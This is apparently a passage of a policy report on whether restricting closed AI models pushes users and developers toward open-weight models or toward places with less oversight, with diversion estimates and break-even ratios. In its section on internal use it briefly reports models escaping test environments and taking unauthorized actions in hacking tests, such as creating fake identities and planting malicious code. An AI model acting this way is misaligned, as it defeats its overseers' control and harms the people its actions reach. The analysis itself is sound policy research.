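Even good data from July would be hard to interpret, because Fable 5 came back on different terms. Until July 7, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it, and after that they had to pay extra. Anthropic had also added a filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' method more than 99 percent of the time but flags harmless coding requests more often. When the filter blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Someone who used Fable 5 less in July might have been reacting to the price or the filter rather than to the three weeks without it.

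Some of the drop would have happened anyway. According to Constellation Research, Anthropic had planned from the start to charge subscribers extra for Fable 5 beginning June 23. Even without the government's order, many subscribers would probably have used it less in the last week of June.

Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban is a partial comparison. In the four weeks after it ended, Italian programmers' output was within 1 percent of its earlier level, relative to programmers in France and Portugal. The newest users' output was still about 8 percent below its earlier level, though that difference was borderline statistically significant. This suggests that most people had gone back to ChatGPT, but Bonabi and colleagues measured code, not chatbot use. Italians also had few other models to get used to during the ban.

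The largest effect of a short withdrawal may be on how customers prepare for the next one. *Quantitative Analysis* quotes TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure company, warning customers not to depend on a single model from a single provider. OpenRouter began offering a service that combines several models and advertised it as matching Fable 5 at half the price. Both companies profit when customers use more than one model, but the advice is sensible for businesses that stopped working on the night of June 12.

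Governments face the same problem on a larger scale. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes how some countries treat Chinese open-weight models as insurance against American pressure, although China could restrict its companies' future models too. If more customers and governments keep an open-weight model ready, many more users could switch to it after the next withdrawal than did after this one.

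## Can restrictions move AI work to places with less oversight?

A restriction can also change who develops AI and where. If a government stops its companies from training stronger models, the work may continue in a country with looser rules. If one company holds back, a less careful competitor may win its customers and hire its staff. The next generation of models could then come from developers who take fewer precautions, which would affect far more people than those who lost a service to the restriction.

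### The case against a one-sided pause

Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, made an early and full version of this argument, at a time when campaigners wanted governments to halt the training of models stronger than GPT-4. Belrose assumes that a realistic pause would cover only some Western countries, because any country that stayed out would gain so much. She predicts several consequences:

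- Illegal labs open in the pausing countries and rent hardware abroad to avoid detection.
- The researchers who care least about safety go to work for labs elsewhere, possibly without leaving home.
- Governments outside the pause spend more on AI to get ahead while they can.
- Legal companies look for loopholes in the definition of a banned model.

She also expects chips to keep improving during the pause. If their performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years, it will be 16 times as high after a ten-year pause, and AI capabilities could then jump suddenly. The Astral Codex Ten post *Pause For Thought* describes a related worry, that the companies most likely to obey a pause are the ones that care most about safety.

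The break-even formula depends on whether the restriction causes rivals to do extra work. If a Chinese company was going to train a certain model anyway, an American pause only lets it catch up. That may alarm the Pentagon, but it does not add to the total harm unless the missing American model would have helped people defend themselves. A pause backfires when it gives rivals money, staff, chips or political support that they use to build something they would not otherwise have built.

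### Could the work actually move?

Supporters of a pause reply that frontier training needs huge numbers of advanced chips, most of which are in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, the United States accounts for 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022, and China for about 10 percent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely, and estimates China's total at the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100s, about 14 percent of the world total it cites. Smugglers may have brought more than 100,000 chips into China in 2024, but according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, closing the gap with the big American companies would take millions.

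But developers can use chips without owning them or living near them. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Chinese companies have responded by legally renting the same chips in other countries. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models partly in Southeast Asian data centers, and that Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal for 15,000 advanced chips in Japan. *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (Irish Times, 2025) adds that the companies usually lease data centers that non-Chinese firms own and run.

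This is the clearest case of a restriction relocating AI work, and it may also have made the work harder to monitor. Chinese companies could also legally rent chips inside the United States, but Tan thinks they mostly prefer other countries because American intelligence agencies can see more of what happens in American data centers.

It is less clear that the case supports Belrose. The restriction targeted the Chinese companies, not careful developers who then lost ground to careless ones. Some of the rentals are also small. The startup INF Tech used about 2,300 chips in Indonesia, enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train one. And the United States could still close this route, because the chips are American. A bill that has passed the House of Representatives would treat remote access as an export. Tan warns that the extra paperwork might push foreign data centers toward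 Chinese chips, though China has few to spare for now.

Another reply is that a pause would slow the followers as well, because they learn which methods work by studying the leaders' models and can train their own models on those models' answers. Belrose partly accepts this, since she assumes that progress outside the pause would continue at a somewhat reduced pace. Nobody knows how much it would slow. Open-weight models have stayed roughly four to ten months behind closed ones at hacking, which is consistent with their developers copying the leaders, but also with everyone buying better chips and discovering the same methods at about the same time. If the followers are copying, they would stall soon after the leaders stopped, but if they are advancing independently, they would overtake the leaders within a year.

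A restriction can cover several countries. In the comments on Belrose's post, one critic described a national pause as a stopgap until there are international rules. Belrose replied that nobody can assume those rules would follow. She opposes a worldwide pause anyway, because she fears that a body strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

Less ambitious rules can also reach across borders. The European Union's AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, and *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) notes that some scholars see its provisions on location as an attempt to stop developers from escaping the law by moving. A company that moves from Paris to Dubai still has to comply if it sells to European customers. The law has little effect on a model that the company trains and sells only outside the EU.

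### What happened under carbon prices

Economists have studied a similar problem in climate policy for decades. When a government charges companies for the carbon dioxide they emit, some production may move to countries that don't. This is called carbon leakage. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 64 studies of it.

In the simulations reviewed, an average of 27 percent of the emissions a country cuts reappear elsewhere. Individual estimates range from −8 percent, meaning that emissions elsewhere also fall, to 90 percent. Studies of what companies actually did mostly found smaller shifts. Carbon markets had no statistically significant effect on international trade or on how much companies shifted emissions to their own plants elsewhere. But new investment did move, even under China's pilot schemes, where the average carbon price was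 only $5 a tonne. The shift was more pronounced in industries with less money tied up in buildings and machines.

*Factsheet Klimaallianzen* (2026), from Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), explains why the measured effects are small. Factories are hard to move, most carbon prices have been low, and governments have protected the industries most at risk, for example by giving them free permits. So the effects were measured under fairly mild restrictions, and a ban on training frontier models would be stricter.

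A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, so a carbon price keeps almost three-quarters of its benefit even if 27 percent of the emissions it prevents reappear elsewhere. But an AI restriction would lose all of its benefit if 27 percent of the work it stopped moved to developers who were 3.7 times as dangerous as the original ones.

Data centers are hard to move, but researchers can change employers, and copying a model's weights takes only hours. If AI companies respond to a restriction as other companies have responded to carbon regulation, most existing data centers would stay where they are and some new ones would be built abroad.

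The review also supports the case for broad agreements. In the simulations, covering another 10 percent of the world's emissions lowered leakage by nearly 5 percentage points. In one simulation, leakage from European climate policy fell from 28 to 3 percent if China joined. By Epoch AI's count, more than 80 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and China, so an agreement between those two countries would leave far fewer places for AI work to move.

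Some digital businesses move more easily. Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, studied initial coin offerings, in which startups raise money by selling digital tokens. In July 2017 the main American financial regulator announced that existing securities law could apply to many of these sales. Europe then gained about 14 more offerings a month than other regions did. The researchers do not claim that the announcement caused this. Coin offerings were booming worldwide, and the study measures growth in the number of offerings, not percentage growth. If Europe already had more offerings, the boom alone would have produced a gap like this. Coin offerings also don't need data centers, so they are probably a better guide to where AI companies might register than to where they would train models.

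### Do rivals gain when one developer holds back?

In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude in a dispute over Anthropic's safety limits. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks hours later. OpenAI may have taken nearly all of the lost business. It is harder to say whether the substitute was more dangerous. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics think its agreement leaves the military too much freedom, including to monitor US citizens.

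The roles were reversed that summer. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, while Anthropic said its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards it had set out, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By early September, OpenAI was preparing a broad release that limited the strongest hacking features to trusted testers. Anthropic released updated models at the same time, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI probably lost few customers over a delay of a few weeks, and any who went to Anthropic chose a company with broadly similar safety practices.

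The relative harm depends on which rival gains. In a set of safety grades covered by Axios, Anthropic and OpenAI earned A's and B's for information sharing, risk assessment and governance. They and Google DeepMind scored far above xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. These grades partly measure what companies publish, and a company with no published safety framework may still take some precautions, as Z.ai did when it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3.

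There is little evidence that Chinese developers gained from the American restrictions of June 2026. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) mentions that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic to DeepSeek and that Coinbase and Shopify adopted Chinese models. But these companies wanted to cut costs and could have made the same changes without any restriction, and the data on users switching that month are too weak to settle the question.

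AI companies stand to gain from the argument that restrictions push development elsewhere. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive development to places with minimal oversight, a claim that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticizes as an excuse for sacrificing protections. The fear seems sincere in some cases. In September 2026, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic said publicly that companies keep building partly because they worry about "less responsible" competitors (Fortune, 2026). If every company reasons this way, the fear of falling behind speeds up development even where no restriction exists.

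### When a strict rule drives a provider away

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses game theory to study how safety rules affect companies' spending on safety. In the model, one provider sells access to an AI system to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency pays for it. The provider first decides how much to spend on making the system safer. Each firm then negotiates a fee, decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes, and competes for customers.

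The provider's spending on safety helps every firm, but the provider recovers only part of that value in fees, so it may spend too little. A minimum safety standard can correct this. It has no effect if the companies already exceed it, but a higher standard raises total safety. Meeting the standard costs money, though, and if it is strict enough, using the AI system is no longer profitable.

In a simple version with invented numbers, the system saves a firm 10, accidents cost the firm 4 divided by the safety level, and each unit of safety beyond the first costs 1. The provider adds no safety of its own.

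| Required safety level | Cost of accidents | Cost of safety | Gain left for the firm and the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the firm chooses 2) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 9.0 | 0.6 |
| 11 | 0.4 | 10.0 | −0.4 |

If the required level of safety training is 11, no fee could leave both the provider and its customers better off, so the provider loses its customers and leaves the market. Raising the level from 10 to 11 also hardly reduces accidents, because each extra unit of training helps less than the one before.

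When the provider exits in Tsoy's basic model, the firms go back to working without AI and have no AI accidents. If they can switch to an open-weight model instead, each firm has to do its own safety work, and Tsoy finds that the total amount of safety work is generally lower because nobody makes the shared investment. A very strict rule that covered providers but ignored open-weight models could therefore leave the industry less safe than no rule, if the provider had been doing more safety work than the firms would do by themselves.

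The result depends on some strong assumptions. The model assumes that there is only one provider, the firms are identical, AI does not let any of them drive out the others, and the government enforces its rules perfectly. It also assumes that more safety spending never makes the system less useful, although Reflection's Beam became less willing to answer harmless requests after one stage of safety training. The model covers everyday accidents but not catastrophes, which mostly harm people outside the industry. It doesn't include separate countries, so a provider can leave the market but can't move abroad. Its finding about moderate rules is also disputed. An earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari found that weak rules can reduce safety spending, which Tsoy attributes to that model's simpler treatment of costs and competition.

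### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

A developer that can't release a model, or is afraid to, may still use it internally. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest models can be released safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

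In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff made heavy use of an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, agent work and producing data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company described this as normal research practice, so it is not evidence that a restriction led Anthropic to keep the model internal.

Internal use does prevent some harm. Criminals can't send requests to a model that only employees can reach, the company can monitor everyone who uses it, and competitors have less to copy. But an agent can cause damage without a malicious user, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also seen models escape from test environments. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking skills, it recorded 19 unauthorized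 actions, most of them by Mythos 5. The actions included attempts to create fake identities and to slip malicious code into an open-source project.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and Pistillo, 2025) points out that developers will use the most advanced systems themselves before releasing them. The risks of internal use therefore exist even when a model is later released. A ban on release adds to them only if the company then uses the model more, uses it for longer or checks it less carefully.

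Models kept for internal use could face weaker checks, because a release lets outsiders see what a model can do. Researchers test it, customers complain about it, and defenders can use it to find flaws in their own software. Stix and Pistillo found that governance of internal use appeared to be absent, though some existing laws might cover it if courts read them broadly. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that newer laws, such as California's SB 53, address dangers that can arise inside a company but cover internal use incompletely. One problem is that the line between research, which is often exempt, and deployment is blurry. Another is that regulators can't easily ask about a system they have never heard of. The public learned about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to describe it in a risk report.

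## How large could the effect be for AI?

If a government restricts closed AI models, the effect on total harm depends on what share of the lost use moves to open-weight models (the diversion share) and how much more harm those models do per unit of use. The demand estimates give rough values for the diversion share. Dividing 1 by that share gives the break-even ratio, which is how many times more harmful per unit of use open-weight models would have to be for the restriction to leave total harm unchanged. The table calculates this ratio once with Lisk's data, which end in February 2026, and once with the 69 percent open-weight share that Tunguz reported in June.

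| What disappears | Diversion share, data to February | Break-even ratio | Diversion share, June update | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One closed product | 3% | 33 | 9% | 11 |
| All closed models, if half the market is off OpenRouter | 18% | 5.6 | 41% | 2.4 |
| All closed models, if a third of the market is off OpenRouter | 30% | 3.3 | 58% | 1.7 |

The first row differs so much from the others because when people use one closed product less, about 85 percent of the lost use moves to other closed models. A ban on all closed models removes that option.

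But the ratio of 33 makes a narrow restriction look safer than it is, because it is calculated as if the other closed models were harmless. That may be nearly right if the restricted model has a dangerous ability that its competitors lack. If its competitors are about as risky, the 85 of every 100 lost units of use that move to them still do the same harm, and the restriction prevents only the harm from the other 15. About 18 percent of those 15 go to open-weight models, so the break-even ratio is 5.6 again.

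The effect is much larger when a restriction covers all closed models than when it covers a single product. Suppose one unit of open-weight use does ten times as much harm as one unit of closed use, which does one point of harm. Removing 100 units of a single product's use then adds about 12 points of net harm, while removing 100 units by banning all closed models adds about 80.

Nobody knows the relative harm, and the safety tests so far are compatible with values as far apart as 2 and 20. At 2, a ban on all closed models would reduce harm in three of the table's four estimates for such a ban, but at 20 it would increase harm in all four.

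### When a few users cause most of the harm

These ratios treat all users alike. But as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, many people lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, and the concern is about highly motivated malicious users. Those users may also be much more likely to switch. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much that could matter, with harm measured in points per person per year.

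| | Ordinary users | Malicious users |
|---|---|---|
| People using closed models | 100,000 | 100 |
| Harm each does with a closed model | 0.1 | 20 |
| Harm each does with an open-weight model | 0.2 | 200 |
| Share who switch if all closed models disappear | 18% | 80% |

Before the ban, ordinary users cause 10,000 points of harm and malicious users cause 2,000, for a total of 12,000. After the ban, the 18,000 ordinary users who switch cause 3,600 points and the 80 malicious users who switch cause 16,000. If everyone else stops using AI and does no harm, the total rises 63 percent to 19,600.

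The ban increases total harm because the people who switch to open-weight models do 1.08 points of harm each on average, nine times the 0.12 points per person before the ban. About 18 percent of all users switch, so the break-even ratio is about 5.5. Someone who averaged over all users instead of only those who switch would have wrongly expected the ban to work, because moving everyone to open-weight models would have raised total harm to 40,000 points, only 3.3 times as much as before.

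Different assumptions can just as easily give the opposite result. If malicious users were no more likely to switch than anyone else, the ban would cut total harm from 12,000 points to 7,200. If closed models' safeguards had already driven 80 of the 100 malicious users to open-weight models, those 80 would carry on as before, and the ban would cut the harm caused by all other users from 10,400 points to 6,800.

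Reports on real attackers don't settle which version is closer to the truth. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, could study one hacker in detail because the hacker's AI agent had accidentally put a folder of files on the internet. The hacker had experimented with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex but ran automated attacks with DeepSeek. Unit 42 thinks the American companies' controls probably explain the choice. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believes was connected to the attacks. However, the automated attacks all failed, and the hacker stole data from three organizations by working manually.

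Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes criminals who wanted to run their own models but found them disappointing. One seller of hacking tools called running them "more of a burden than something productive". Commercial models were still the better choice, even for openly malicious users. This was several months before GLM-5.2 came out. The national security site Lawfare describes a hacker who used two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies.

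These reports are easier to reconcile if attackers care about how strict a service is, not whether its model can be downloaded. The hacker in Unit 42's report used DeepSeek through the developer's own online service, and the criminals in Check Point's report compared commercial providers to find the least restrictive. If a government restricted only the most careful developers, some malicious users would probably move to a more permissive closed model. A diversion share for open-weight models doesn't count those users.

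### When one copy is enough

For some dangers, how much people use open-weight models hardly matters. If an open-weight model could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, a terrorist would need to download it only once, whether open-weight models handled 20 or 70 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter.

The effect of restricting closed models depends on which models have the dangerous ability. At first, only the best closed models have it. Restricting them removes the only source, and however many people switch, the models they switch to can't do the same damage. Once an open-weight model catches up, restricting closed models does almost nothing to reduce this danger.

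The first stage tends to be short. Open-weight models are about half a year behind at hacking, and Epoch AI found that they have lagged by an average of four months in general ability since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer match the best models within a year.

For this kind of risk, a restriction's effect depends on whether it lengthens or shortens the first stage. It could shorten that stage if customers who leave closed models pay open-weight developers instead, and the developers use the money to train better models sooner. It could lengthen the stage if it leaves those developers with less to copy.

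Estimates of catastrophic risk are forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity on the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4 percent if two safety measures were also in place. These measures would require the most advanced models to be closed and protected against jailbreaks, and companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

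The difference between 1.25 and 0.4 percent amounts to at least 850 expected deaths a year. That is not far below the 1,142 deaths a year that Jarvis and colleagues attributed to Germany's phase-out, but it is much less certain. DNA screening accounts for an unknown part of the benefit. The experts were also considering a world in which nobody could download a leading model, so they weren't estimating the effect of users moving from closed models to open-weight ones.

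The same experts badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Most expected no model to match a top team of virologists on a difficult troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Nobody can check their estimates of epidemic risk in the same way.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a later survey about a trial of how much AI helps people with laboratory work. Forecasters predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double. If they are right, the risk grows much more slowly than the help a model gives, so tests of helpfulness will exaggerate the relative harm.

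### How well does the comparison with nuclear power hold up?

Governments restrict both nuclear power and advanced AI for fear of a disaster, and both have a readily available substitute with fewer protections. But the conclusion that restriction increases harm is far more secure for nuclear power. Coal is about 870 times as deadly as nuclear power per unit of electricity, and it replaced about 65 percent of Germany's lost nuclear output. On those figures, the extra coal power caused about 565 times as many deaths as the closures prevented. Even if that estimate were 500 times too high, the phase-out would still have increased deaths from accidents and pollution. If open-weight models replaced 18 percent of the lost use of closed models, they would have to be about 3,100 times as harmful as closed models to produce the same ratio.

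Coal plants and reactors produce the same electricity, but one AI model can be much weaker than another. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6 from February. Someone who switched to GLM-5.2 from the strongest closed model would escape that model's safeguards but also lose some ability to do damage.

That loss matters only for difficult tasks. For hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated from the developers' advertised prices that the average task cost $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. In a similar comparison, the estimates were $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A single figure for relative harm therefore can't cover all tasks, because the open-weight model may be just as dangerous and much cheaper for a simple crime but useless for the hardest attacks.

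Closed AI models can also replace one another more easily than reactors can. When Germany shut down some of its reactors, the others could not make up the lost output because they were already running near full capacity. If one closed model disappears, others can usually take over, provided their developers have enough chips. Shutting down a single reactor is therefore more like restricting all closed models than restricting one.

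Averages also work better for electricity than for AI. Coal power causes the same pollution whether it runs a hospital or a casino, but the harm from an AI model depends heavily on who uses it and why.

The harm from coal is also steady enough to estimate from emissions and death rates, so Jarvis and colleagues could ask how likely a nuclear disaster would have to be to justify the phase-out. That method requires the harm on one side to be reasonably well known. For AI, the worst harms are rare or have never happened, and they could come from either kind of model. A closed model could contribute to a catastrophe if someone found a jailbreak or an agent escaped from a test, so we would be comparing two unknown risks.

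Time also affects the two cases differently. Germany's grid became cleaner as wind and solar power grew, so each terawatt-hour of lost nuclear output did less damage. Open-weight models, however, become more capable every few months. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. The attacks worked on six releases and cost about $1,000 each. A model like this can therefore make it dangerous to publish a fix before users have the update.

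Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, whereas Germany can still close its remaining coal plants. This makes a bad release worse, but it is a reason to oppose a restriction only if the restriction led to the release. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights five days after Anthropic disabled Fable 5, and it must have been developing the model for much longer. A long restriction could have more influence, because developers would have time to respond to the extra demand.

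### The case that the effect is large

Suppose a government cut off every strong closed model at the end of 2026. Open-weight models are already popular. Hall cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight. On the June figures, at least 41 percent of the lost use would move to open-weight models, and the ban would backfire if they were more than 2.4 times as harmful as the closed ones. Malicious users would have the most reason to switch, and they could choose versions with the refusals already removed.

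Defenders would lose their best tools at the same time. The formula assumes that people who stop using AI cause no harm, but a hospital that can no longer use a strong model to find flaws in its software becomes easier to attack, and attackers who already use open-weight models could still use them.

Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI and using it to develop malicious software. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so these groups may show what attackers do when they have less access to American models. But they might have chosen a Chinese model anyway, and other things could have contributed to the increase.

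Harm would also become harder to see. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that when governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, activity moves from services that someone can partly audit to settings with very little oversight. The paper makes this argument against restrictions on open-weight models, but it applies at least as well to restrictions on closed models, because users can switch to private copies of open-weight models, which are among the hardest to supervise.

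Gomes's evidence is mostly about evasion. In one survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organization had banned. Many of those employees were probably using ordinary chatbots such as ChatGPT with the usual safeguards, which weakens the ban but does not make the tool more dangerous.

### The case that the effect is small

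Real restrictions have been much narrower than a ban on all closed models. The US government's June 2026 order covered two Anthropic models for less than three weeks, and most people who lost them probably went back to another Claude model. When 85 percent of the lost use moves to other closed models, the total harm can't change much unless the few people who leave closed models are unusually dangerous.

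Safeguards may have already driven the most dangerous people away from closed models. Those who remain are either getting around the safeguards or need a stronger model than they can download. A restriction takes away the second group's best tool. The hacker who attacked at least 14 companies with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 might have done less damage with the open-weight models of the time. According to Lawfare, open-weight models speed up expert attackers but cannot yet run a whole campaign by themselves.

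Ordinary users who switch probably add little harm. Most would use a hosted copy and have no reason to remove its refusals, and GLM-5.2 was only somewhat worse than closed models at resisting hijacking. Many people might not switch at all. In research that Eastwood describes for the MIT Sloan School of Management, closed models accounted for about 80 percent of use even though they cost six times as much as open ones. Open-weight use has grown a lot since then, however.

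The case for a small effect is convincing for a restriction on one developer, but much less convincing for a ban on all strong closed models. Such a ban would force even satisfied users to look for a substitute, including some malicious users who had found closed models good enough.

### Which inputs are measured and which are guesses

The two-group example shows which numbers matter most. The table shows how far each input must change, with the others held fixed, before the ban no longer increases harm.

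| Input | Where a real value would come from | Value in the example | Value at which the ban stops backfiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ordinary users who switch | Marketplace data and an assumption about the rest of the market | 18% | None, even at zero |
| Harm from an ordinary user of a closed model (twice as much with an open-weight model) | A guess | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| Number of malicious users on closed models | A guess | 100 | 45 |
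| Share of malicious users who switch | A guess, with a few reports on individual attackers | 80% | 42% |
| Harm from a malicious user of a closed model | Tests of safeguards, plus a guess about damage | 20 | 96 |
| Harm from a malicious user of an open-weight model | Tests of refusals and skill, plus a guess about damage | 200 | 105 |

Economists have studied the share of ordinary users who switch more than any other input, but changing it cannot reverse the result in this example. Even if no ordinary users switch, the 80 malicious users who do cause more harm than all users did before the ban. Even a rough count of malicious users would therefore help more than better estimates of overall demand.

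AI companies are in the best position to count how many banned users switch to another model, since they can see which accounts they ban and what those accounts asked for. But they can't see what those users do next. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that people use open-weight models in so many separate places that researchers struggle to understand the models' spread and impact. A company could report that it banned 100 hackers without knowing whether 10 or 90 of them carried on with another model.

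The example also leaves out catastrophes. If a restriction made a pandemic even slightly more or less likely, that could outweigh everything in the table. An increase of 0.1 percentage points in the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 100,000 people would mean 100 more expected deaths a year. The experts' median forecasts differ by much more than 0.1 points between scenarios, and researchers could not detect so small a change with existing data.

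## Which restrictions send the fewest users to worse substitutes?

A restriction that moves very few users can still increase harm if those few are the dangerous ones. In the invented example of 100,000 ordinary and 100 malicious users, suppose the government requires closed models to have filters that affect only malicious users, instead of banning the models. All the ordinary users stay, so fewer than 0.1 percent of users switch. But if 80 malicious users move to open-weight models and do 200 points of harm each, they cause 16,000 points, compared with the 2,000 that all 100 caused before. The filters reduce harm only if each of the 80 does less than 25 points of harm with the new model.

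Most restriction designs are much better at keeping ordinary users on safeguarded services than at limiting what malicious users can find elsewhere.

### Keeping a safeguarded option open

The simplest way to keep users from moving to open-weight models is to leave another closed model available. When one is available, less than a tenth of the use lost to the restriction goes to open-weight models, according to the demand estimates.

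Removing one model achieves little if the remaining ones are just as dangerous. It also leaves people without an adequate substitute if only the strongest model could do their work.

Governments can also try to improve what people switch to, just as doctors offer methadone to people dependent on heroin. A bill that advanced in Congress in September 2026 would promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Someone who leaves Claude for an American model with careful safety training probably loses less protection than someone who leaves for GLM-5.2. But malicious users can remove the refusals from an American open-weight model too.

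### Limiting functions and checking users

A government or company can restrict a model's dangerous functions without restricting the rest. The filter Anthropic added to Fable 5 sent blocked requests to a weaker model, so users still got an answer without leaving Claude. Most people will hardly notice a limit like this.

A filter can block people whose legitimate work looks dangerous, as Hugging Face's did when it investigated the attack on its systems. It also misses attackers who hide their purpose and doesn't affect those who already use an open-weight model.

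Verified access is meant to help defenders in Hugging Face's position. *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026) describes one example, Anthropic's limits on who could use Mythos. Verified access works best while no open-weight model has the same ability, because people who don't qualify can't get it elsewhere.

But someone has to decide who qualifies for verified access, and a small hospital, a foreign company or an academic may have as good a reason for wanting it as a large American bank. These users are also the most likely to try an open-weight model once one catches up. GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at building attacks after four or five months, so verified access to any one model is useful only for a short time.

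### Giving notice before a change

Advance notice lets customers choose a replacement carefully. A company that expects to lose a model in two months can test another closed model, sign a contract for it and connect it to its software. Anthropic's customers had no such chance in June 2026. The evidence that notice helps comes mostly from power plant closures.

However, the danger continues during the notice period, so giving notice makes little sense if attackers are already exploiting a flaw. Notice also gives malicious users time to prepare. For open-weight models, notice could make the restriction useless, because anyone could download the weights before the deadline. Users can't save a copy of a closed model, but a competitor could use the time to collect its answers and train another model on them.

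### Should governments restrict open-weight models too?

A government could restrict the riskier substitute as well. In a commentary, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams in a US government test, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Supporters of restrictions argue that the safeguards on closed models protect far less when anyone can download a model without them.

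In September and October 2026, hackers broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the attack used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The case shows that the danger is real, but an American restriction would not have stopped someone outside the United States from downloading that model.

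A ban on Chinese AI models would be hard to enforce even within the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* explains that copies are available on many websites and file-sharing networks, and that a company can run one in a data center with no internet connection. Companies also modify these models and add their own data, until it is hard to say whether the result is a Chinese model or an American one.

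The law also limits how far the US can restrict Chinese open models. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) notes that putting a Chinese developer on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, restricts what Americans may sell to it but does not stop them from downloading its public models. A ban under emergency economic powers would face an exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout thinks rules on services and transactions are more likely to survive in court.

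These arguments are strong against a ban on possessing a model but weaker against rules for companies that host one. Most people use a copy on someone else's servers, and a government can require an American host to add filters and check its customers. CNAS recommends testing standards for these hosts, along with official risk assessments of advanced Chinese models within 72 hours of their release. That would be a big change from how the government handled DeepSeek R1. According to the CNAS commentary, which Just Security also carried, the government tested the model within a week of its release but then withheld the results for months.

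Rules for hosts could push users to worse substitutes too. According to War on the Rocks, each added compliance requirement may drive developers to less regulated services, perhaps ones in China with no screening. Determined attackers could also avoid hosts by running a smaller model privately.

Opponents also worry about concentrated power. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that if only companies with closed models may offer the strongest AI, everyone else will have to rent an essential technology from a handful of firms. Stout adds that a ban would protect those firms from competition. This objection is much stronger against a limit on all open-weight models than against a limit on Chinese ones, provided that good American open-weight models exist.

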